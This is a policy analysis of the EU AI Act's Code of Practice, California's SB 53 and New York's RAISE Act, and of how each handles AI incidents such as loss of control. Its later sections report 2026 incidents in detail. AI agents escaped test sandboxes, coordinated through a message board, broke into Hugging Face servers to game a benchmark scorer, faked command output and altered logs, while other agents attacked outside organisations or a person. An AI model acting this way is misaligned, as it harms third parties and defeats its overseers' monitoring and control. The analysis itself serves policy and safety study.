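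Near misses can reach the AI Office by a slower route. If a near miss seriously undermines the developer's argument that a model is acceptably safe, the developer must update its report on the model within a reasonable time and send the update to the Office within five working days of approving it. But the developer decides whether its own argument still holds, and the Code sets no fixed deadline for deciding.

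### Who signed

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole Code, along with smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha.

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" (Euronews, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supports AI safety (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*) but criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach" (TechInformed). The rest deals with transparency and copyright, so xAI's objection was not to the four catastrophic or manipulative risks. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

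Refusing to sign the Code of Practice does not exempt a company from Article 55. If Meta provides a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has the same legal duties as a company that signed. It has more freedom to choose how it meets them, but it must persuade the Commission that its methods are adequate, so it can be less certain of the result.

### What the Commission can do

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, and order corrective measures. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Commission can also order a company to take a model off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*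 (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper Yicai.

A small staff holds these substantial powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* and Yicai, they have help from a panel of 60 independent experts, a scientific adviser from the University of Oxford, and channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

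The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, as of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies to later requests about agents that broke out of tests.

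### The six risks

The table covers the risks the Code names and what signatories must do about them. The underlying duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk is law, so it also applies to companies that did not sign.

| Risk | Does the Code name it? | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | Yes, as a specified risk | Assess it for every model, set tiers, and reduce it if unacceptable |
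| Large-scale cyberattack | Yes, as a specified risk | The same |
| Loss of control | Yes, as a specified risk | The same |
| Harmful interaction among agents | As a source of risk, including collusion and conflict | Consider it when identifying risks |
| Extreme concentration of power | As an example of a further risk | Consider it, and assess it fully if it is systemic |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No, though harm to "society as a whole" comes close | Assess it only if the company identifies it as systemic |

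These rules are much firmer on the first three risks than anything in NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or the high-risk rules. The text at least mentions the fourth and fifth, but a developer could consider either, conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, and do nothing more.

The duties to assess and reduce risk apply before harm occurs, while the duty to report an incident generally applies only afterwards. It is less clear whether the duties to assess and reduce risk apply before a model's release. Article 55 includes risks that come from development, and signatories promise to stop developing a model whose risks are unacceptable. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about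 what this means for accidents during testing.

It is also unclear whether the rules cover a model that its developer uses only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal processes are exempt, but the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. That suggests a developer's internal coding agent could bring its model under the rules. However, the Act's definition of putting a system into service covers a company's own use only "in the Union". A developer that used an unreleased model solely at its offices in California could argue that the rules did not yet apply.

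### Too speculative, or too lenient?

One objection to these rules is that the four specified risks are too speculative for binding law. NIST left loss of control out of its Generative AI Profile for much the same reason. A regulator can show that a hiring tool discriminates, but nobody can check an estimate that a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping human control. Companies could spend large sums preparing for scenarios that never happen, and be fined because officials found those scenarios more plausible than the companies did.

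This is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities, but the Code does not require them. A company can express its estimate as a word such as "moderate". It must still run the tests, and whether a model can find software vulnerabilities or disable a monitor is an empirical question. The binding part of the law is also more general than the objection suggests. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks, while the four categories come from the Code, which companies are free to reject. The duties fall on a small number of developers that can afford them. The 2026 break-ins also make it hard to dismiss at least the risk of cyber offence as speculation.

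The Code's measures have some expert support. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields ranging from AI safety to discrimination about 27 ways of reducing systemic risk. Three stood out as effective and feasible: incident reports and sharing of security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The Code includes a version of each. The survey took place before anyone had tried these measures under the Act, so it recorded what experts expected to work.

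The opposite and more serious objection is that the Code leaves too much to providers. They write the scenarios, choose the tiers and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code's quality standard also depends partly on them. Methods must generally be "state of the art", which means better than best practice, and best practice is whatever providers of these models accept as best.

Some of this freedom is unavoidable. There is no agreed measure of how close a model is to escaping control, and any number the drafters had set in July 2025 might already be useless. The Code also limits the freedom in ways that a voluntary company policy does not. The AI Office can test the model itself, and it sees the company's criteria and reasons with no redactions except those required by national security law.

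Those limits will work only if the Office uses them. It receives the framework of every signatory that develops these models, so it can compare the companies' thresholds for loss of control. If one developer tolerates ten times as many successful attempts to evade monitoring as another, the Office can ask the first to justify the difference, but the Act does not require it to.

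## California's and New York's laws built around catastrophe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses numbers to define catastrophe, while the EU's definition of systemic risk has none. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which uses the same definitions, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

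Both laws apply to a few companies and to a few ways a model could contribute to a disaster. They leave out discrimination, privacy and most other subjects that compliance frameworks cover.

### Whom and what SB 53 covers

The full text of California's law is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so the 10,000 chips that would reach the EU's in 12 days would need about 116 days to reach California's. Most duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with less revenue could train a frontier model and have only the lighter duties, such as reporting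 incidents. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
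- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These routes can matter as much as the numbers. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find weaknesses in a hospital's network, directs the attack itself, and 60 patients die. The death toll is above the threshold, but the second route probably does not apply because people supervised the attack. The same attack by an unsupervised agent would count. The EU's Code of Practice covers both attacks.

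The third route, evading control, is another name for loss of control. It counts only if the incident could also reach one of the two thresholds. But because the definition concerns a risk, a developer has to consider an escape that could foreseeably lead to mass harm even if no model has ever escaped.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

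### A company's own policy becomes a duty

A large developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The law lists ten subjects for it to cover, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models internally. The last subject expressly includes the risk of models circumventing oversight, which is more specific about loss of control than anything in NIST's 2023 framework.

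The developer has to describe its approach to each subject, but the law sets no standard for an adequate approach. A company could set its thresholds very high and still comply. SB 53 adds a penalty for breaking the kind of policies that companies such as Anthropic had adopted voluntarily. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which for a large company is far below the EU's maximum fine. A California developer can also rewrite a framework it finds inconvenient if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

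Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify any of this. Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does strengthen whistleblowing. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. The state could learn of a near miss this way if an employee is willing to report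 it.

### Which incidents require harm first

The law defines four kinds of *critical safety incident*, and every frontier developer must report any such incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

| Incident | Does harm have to come first? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal | Yes, a death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Yes, apparently above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold |
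| Loss of control of a model | Yes, but one death or injury is enough |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No, but the event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to a death or injury. The developer might never learn that the stolen model was involved in the harm.

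Stix and colleagues pointed out that loss of control is on the list, but only when it kills or injures somebody. Neither the coding system that deleted a production database in 2025 nor the agent that caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services would qualify. The law does not define loss of control, so a developer would also have to choose among competing definitions.

The fourth kind is the exception. As Sidhu and colleagues observe, the deception clause determines whether an event is reportable at all before it does harm. It has several conditions, and they produce some odd results when a model copies itself to a rented server and staff delete the copy an hour later:

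- If the model falsified its logs to hide the transfer, and this shows materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report it.
- If the model used a badly secured account and left accurate logs, it deceived nobody. The developer has no duty to report, although the model escaped just as successfully.
- If the model deceived a customer instead, the clause does not apply, because the target must be the developer.
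- If the developer was running a test to see whether the model would falsify logs, the event is exempt. A test of something else, such as hacking skill, may not be, because nobody designed it to elicit deception.

The exemption for tests is sensible because developers deliberately try to provoke deception in them, and reporting every success would obscure the cases that surprised them. The first two results are harder to defend. How a model escaped may be evidence of its intentions, but a state trying to prevent harm would want to know about both escapes.

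A separate rule sets a 24-hour deadline when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rule does little to fill the gap because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

### New York's two versions

New York began with a different design. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) contains the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. That version defined *critical harm* as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers would have had to report "safety incidents", which included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting without a user's request. An event would have counted even if it hurt nobody, as long as it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

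New York replaced that version within months. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she proposed a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders strengthened before agreeing to it. She signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to another law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word.

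| | SB 53 | RAISE as first signed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable after a death or injury | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Reportable after a death or injury |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | No | Yes | No |
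| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's amended law has a stricter casualty threshold than the first version, because it also covers disasters with between 51 and 99 victims. But it is much weaker on early warning, since the first version required earlier reports. The casualty threshold is therefore a separate choice from whether to wait for harm before requiring a report.

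Hochul's concern about specificity had merit. A model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" could be an agent that tidies a folder without being asked. The requirement for evidence of increased risk would have excluded most such cases, but each developer would have had to decide what counted as evidence.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the state's law, funded by fees from large developers. Unlike California's emergency office, it can add reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. It could perhaps use that power to require reports of near misses without going back to the legislature. Any alternative schedule for the summaries on internal use also needs the office's approval.

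### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether criteria for escalating AI incidents catch the cases they should. They wrote eight criteria of their own for deciding which incidents need international coordination, drawing on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance. They did not run incidents through California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act, so their results do not measure how many incidents California's law would catch.

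An assessor applies the criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Do existing rules exclude the field, as they often do with military uses?
3. Did a model help with a CBRN weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? Any of these triggers escalation at once, with or without harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
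5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects another country?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems?

Each incident falls into one of three groups. *Escalate* means countries need to coordinate, *alert* means they should share information or offer support, and *discard* means no international response is needed.

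| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-backed hackers using Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a person |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

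In the loss-of-control case, a volunteer software maintainer rejected the coding agent's proposed change, and the agent researched the volunteer and then attacked them publicly. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. An alert seems about right for an event that affected one person. But the third criterion was meant to escalate a loss of developer control immediately, and it did not escalate this one. SB 53 would probably not require a report, since the agent physically injured nobody and there is no sign that it deceived its developer.

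Ten incidents are too few to give a detection rate, and Gomez and colleagues chose them to cover different kinds of risk. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. Two of the escalations also look doubtful. The deepfakes and the psychological harm passed the severity test after the team grouped many small cases together, but the test requires level 4 in at least one category of harm, and the paper puts neither of them at that level in any category.

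### Four weaknesses in the existing rules

The study is more useful when it compares these cases with the incident rules in the EU and California. Gomez and colleagues identify four features that make serious problems easy to miss.

The first is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may see a model help somebody with a weapon, or lose control of the model's weights, but it usually cannot see what happens next. Those who eventually see the harm may not know that a model was involved. In public health, by contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would apply the same logic to AI where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the result.

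They slightly understate the problem in California. They give death, injury or property damage as the condition for reporting stolen weights, but that wording comes from SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers. The reporting duty applies only after a death or bodily injury.

Judging incidents one at a time can also hide their combined harm. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. One image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while millions would rate 4 or 5. SB 53's thresholds also apply to a single incident, so a model that seriously injured 30 people in each of five unrelated accidents would injure 150 without reaching the threshold. EU rules for the financial sector already require firms to add up computer incidents that have the same root cause.

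Some thresholds are also impossible to test in practice. To apply the EU AI Act's category for infringements of fundamental rights protections, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what infringes each one, and find signs of that in its own data. California's numerical thresholds are far easier to apply, but they leave out a wide range of less severe harms. The EU's financial rules fall in between, with several measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

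Finally, incident rules treat continuing harm as if it were an event. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This pattern has no start date and no single incident to report. If it counted as an incident, the duty to report would never end, and if it didn't, nobody would have to report it.

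They propose copying how banks handle fraud. A bank expects some losses, monitors them, and escalates when they exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would similarly report an abnormal rise in a known harm. This could work, but companies would first have to agree on what to measure, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish figures on overlapping but different problems. It also raises a moral problem that tolerating fraud losses does not. If the baseline is half a million vulnerable users a week, developers would have nothing to report as long as that number stayed stable.

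### Moderate harm to many people

A law built around catastrophe has the opposite gap from NIST's framework, which covers discrimination in detail but has little on AI systems escaping human control. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but far fewer than 50 serious injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 would generally not require such a breach to be reported.

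Large thefts can also fall below the laws' $1 billion threshold. If an unsupervised agent stole $500 from each of a million people, the total would be $500 million, half the threshold. If a hiring model wrongly rejected 100,000 women, or any larger number, the harm would not count because discrimination is not one of the three routes the laws cover.

Other laws already cover much of this, including theft and discrimination, and SB 53 adds to existing duties without replacing them. The harm's connection to the model can still get lost. An agency that handles data breaches will count the 10,000 victims, but it may not ask whether the same model is likely to do the same thing at another company.

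There is still a good case for a high threshold. California's legislators wanted to monitor the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies whose systems are less advanced. A developer can plan more easily for a disaster of a stated size than for every possible harm. A small state office can also read a few serious reports more carefully than thousands of minor ones. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and gather evidence for later regulation.

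This is convincing for the framework duty, which would become unmanageable if it covered everything a model might do wrong, but much less so for incident reports. A report needs little more than a date, a plain description and the reason the event qualifies, so it takes a large company almost no effort. The argument about evidence even counts against the present definition. Disasters with more than 50 casualties should be very rare, and a state that mostly waits for deaths or injuries before it requires reports will collect little evidence for its next law. New York's first version, with its filter for increased risk, would have collected more evidence.

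### The four questions

The table applies to both laws, since their definitions are the same.

| Risk | Do the laws name it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | Yes | Excludes information already available elsewhere |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Yes | The model must act without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Yes, as evading control | Reportable only after death or injury, unless the model deceives its developer |
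| Harmful interaction among agents | No | Counts only if a single incident fits a listed route |
| Extreme concentration of power | No | Need not involve mass injury or property damage |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No | Has no single incident |

Large developers must assess the first three risks under a published framework and follow that framework, but they decide what it requires.

These laws are clearer than the EU's on the third question. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model, and its framework must cover internal use. The law would therefore apply to a California company that ran an unreleased model only in its own offices. But the public transparency report is due only at release, so outsiders may learn little about such a model.

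The framework duty applies before harm occurs. The duty to report an incident does so only through the deception clause.

### Where the laws stand in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force for 11 months. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, which should show whether companies are reporting anything. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend any changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer by 1 January, but its review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Illinois has already enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating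 the Frontier* (2026).

Congress could override all three states' laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law that pre-empts it. In June, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. They then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set a uniform national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. None of these proposals had become law by early December,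 and any still pending will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the company's own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law did not cover that break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. He also wrote SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which revive parts of that bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

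## AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026

The break-in that led OpenAI to ask for a stronger SB 53 was one of several incidents in 2026. In each, AI agents that a developer was training or testing got into other organisations' computers or misused their services. None of the published accounts mentions a death or injury, so the incidents are hard to classify under laws that define catastrophe by casualties. They are still useful for checking whether a framework applies before release and before serious harm.

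| Developer | What its agents reached | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May | Outside researchers published evidence in September |
| OpenAI | A German-language wiki, which agents used as a message board | A press report, which OpenAI then confirmed |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and several other services, in July | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later |
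| Anthropic | Three outside organisations | Anthropic disclosed it |
| Google | Three companies | Google disclosed it in September |

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in is the best documented, because OpenAI published its own findings and let outsiders read the agents' records.

In May and June OpenAI was training several internal research models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service inside the company's network, and the service gradually became a message board. On 26 May an agent found a way onto the internet. By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it crashed. Security staff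 repaired the service, incidentally erasing the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and were online again.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. The benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

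Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions. They used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of its servers and take a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI (2026) had earlier reported that the agents got into four accounts on four other online services.

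METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, although each was in a separate sandbox, and that 700 joined the attack. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

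The agents were trying to raise their test scores. Within four hours they had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they inferred from the benchmark's paper that the scoring program might also check their method. They most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check their method, so the attack did not raise their scores.

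This is reward hacking on a much larger scale than usual. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the UK AI Security Institute had already documented frontier models cheating on tests, but that this time the shortcut went through somebody else's live system.

Some of the agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but stayed focused on the goal. Another paused, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

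This was loss of control under the wording of the EU's Code of Practice, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents, but not under Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition, because OpenAI could still stop the tests once it understood what was happening. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, it looks like a deviation. The agents got past OpenAI's isolation twice in six weeks, which weakens Bengio and colleagues' judgement that current systems lack the capabilities to defeat oversight. But the agents were trying to get a better score, and neither OpenAI nor Greenblatt describes them as trying to prevent a shutdown.

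### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI could have acted sooner. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using the board, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

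Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous agent system but did not know which model powered it. OpenAI's own alert followed on 19 July, and staff connected the two incidents the next day.

OpenAI already had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. The company also found that the normal ChatGPT setup could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold on this benchmark. METR and Redwood could not check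 either claim, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover safeguards.

If the claims are roughly right, the models were far more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been with customers using them. Most compliance frameworks assume the opposite and emphasize what happens after release.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

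### Breaking out, or picking the wrong target

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. It had found information online and guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test. By this account, Gemini misjudged the limits of the test, whereas OpenAI's agents bypassed barriers meant to contain them.

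The difference affects what the developer should fix, though it may not matter much to the companies whose systems Gemini entered. A network containing only permitted targets would have prevented Gemini's mistake. OpenAI thought it had such a network, but its agents found a way out. The difference also matters for assessing future risk. Of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for severe loss of control, Gemini met capability and opportunity, but only OpenAI's agents clearly showed a propensity to ignore limits they had noticed.

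Stanciuc describes Anthropic's case as a break-out in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. This case is harder to classify because the model may have known the organisations were off limits, or it may have mistaken them for part of the exercise.

Most of the evidence on the RubyGems attack comes from outside OpenAI. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attribute hundreds of malicious packages uploaded on 11 May to internal OpenAI agents that were looking up information on the web. They found that the agents had tried to steal users' access keys, but do not know whether the agents succeeded. They had the public packages but not the agents' reasoning. RubyGems suspended new registrations during the attack, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems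 Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

In a blog post, Willison (2026) finds the attribution convincing, mainly because the packages fetched files in much the same way as the agents in the wiki incident, which OpenAI had confirmed were its own. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI accepts that its agents used RubyGems, but says they did so for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they tried to exploit security flaws.

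Both accounts could be partly right. Many of the packages did collect public documents from British government websites, but an agent with a harmless task can still do harm if it takes over someone else's servers to do that task.

### One break-in under five sets of rules

The table takes the Hugging Face break-in through each framework. It treats NIST's October 2026 practices as if they had existed in July.

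| Framework | How it would classify the break-in | What it would then require | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | A "control incident" in the October practices, with no obvious category in the 2023 framework | Nothing, though NIST suggests ways to contain or terminate agents quickly | Agents took significant actions that nobody had instructed and broke the limits on their task |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A failure of the management system, if the certificate covers research | Correct the failure and reassess the risk | Staff saw warnings and did not pass them to the people who needed them |
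| EU high-risk rules | Outside the rules | Nothing | A hacking benchmark is not a listed use, and the requirements begin only in December 2027 |
| EU systemic-risk rules | A serious incident, if the Act covers the models and the harm was serious enough | Report to the AI Office, reassess the risk and consider corrective measures | Agents compromised a real company's servers and took private data |
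| SB 53 | Probably not a critical safety incident | No incident report, but the developer must still follow its own published framework | Nobody was hurt, and the deception clause is a doubtful fit |

NIST's guidance would give a company the most accurate label but would not require it to act. The 2023 framework's passage on unacceptable risk would support OpenAI's later decision to pause training until it had better safeguards, but OpenAI was free to decide otherwise.

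An ISO auditor would be good at finding the organisational failure. The alert of 27 June left a record, and an auditor could ask who had the authority to stop the test, what information they had and why the late-May observations never reached them. The auditor would not test whether the next model was likely to do the same thing. A company could also avoid these questions by certifying only its commercial products.

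The EU's high-risk rules have their own reporting duty in Article 73, which requires providers to promptly notify national authorities of serious incidents arising from the use of a high-risk system (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). If one of these models had broken into Hugging Face from a hiring tool it was running, Article 73 could have applied once in force, even though the damage would have been the same.

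The break-in involves two of the systemic risks specified in the Code, cyber offence and loss of control. Whether it was a "serious incident" depends on terms that DLA Piper (2025) calls undefined or vaguely described. Taking private data could breach EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and compromising dozens of servers could be serious harm to property. If either applies, the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would have started around 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

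Pho reported that California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in. That is probably right, but the law's deception clause could arguably apply. Some agents tried to alter logs, and in more than 7% of the transcripts an agent faked the displayed results of commands. ExploitGym was a test of hacking, so the exemption for tests designed to provoke deception might not have applied.

However, Greenblatt found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that the trials with faked results were easy to notice. The state would also have to show that catastrophic risk had increased. OpenAI's phrase "warning shot" would have helped the state.

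The five rows barely account for the cooperation among hundreds of agents. An agent working alone might have given up, run out of computing budget, or heeded its own doubts. The board let agents divide the work and pick up where others had stopped, and it gave hesitant ones a false source of permission. The Code and NIST's October practices both mention this kind of harmful interaction among agents, but a company could classify the incident as a cyberattack and fix the software flaws without addressing the cooperation. OpenAI went further and is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

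### Does the AI Act reach a model in testing?

Only the EU systemic-risk row in the table has a likely duty to report, and that duty depends on whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model. The European Commission says it does. It told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

The opposing argument comes from the Act's definitions. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, links three of them:

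1. A general-purpose AI model does not include one used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market.
2. A provider is a company that places a model on the market under its own name or trademark.
3. Placing on the market means making a model available in the EU for the first time.

Together, they suggest that a company has no duties as a provider until somebody in the EU can obtain the model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built on such concepts, and that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers on unreleased models.

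The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look for a model that eventually goes on sale. Its provider has to show at release that it properly assessed the risks, including those from development, so it has good reason to start early. In effect, the duty also applies before release.

OpenAI says that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype never intended for the public. The exemption argument is strongest for such models, because there is no later release that could bring their earlier use under the rules. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies still cannot assume that what stays in-house is out of scope.

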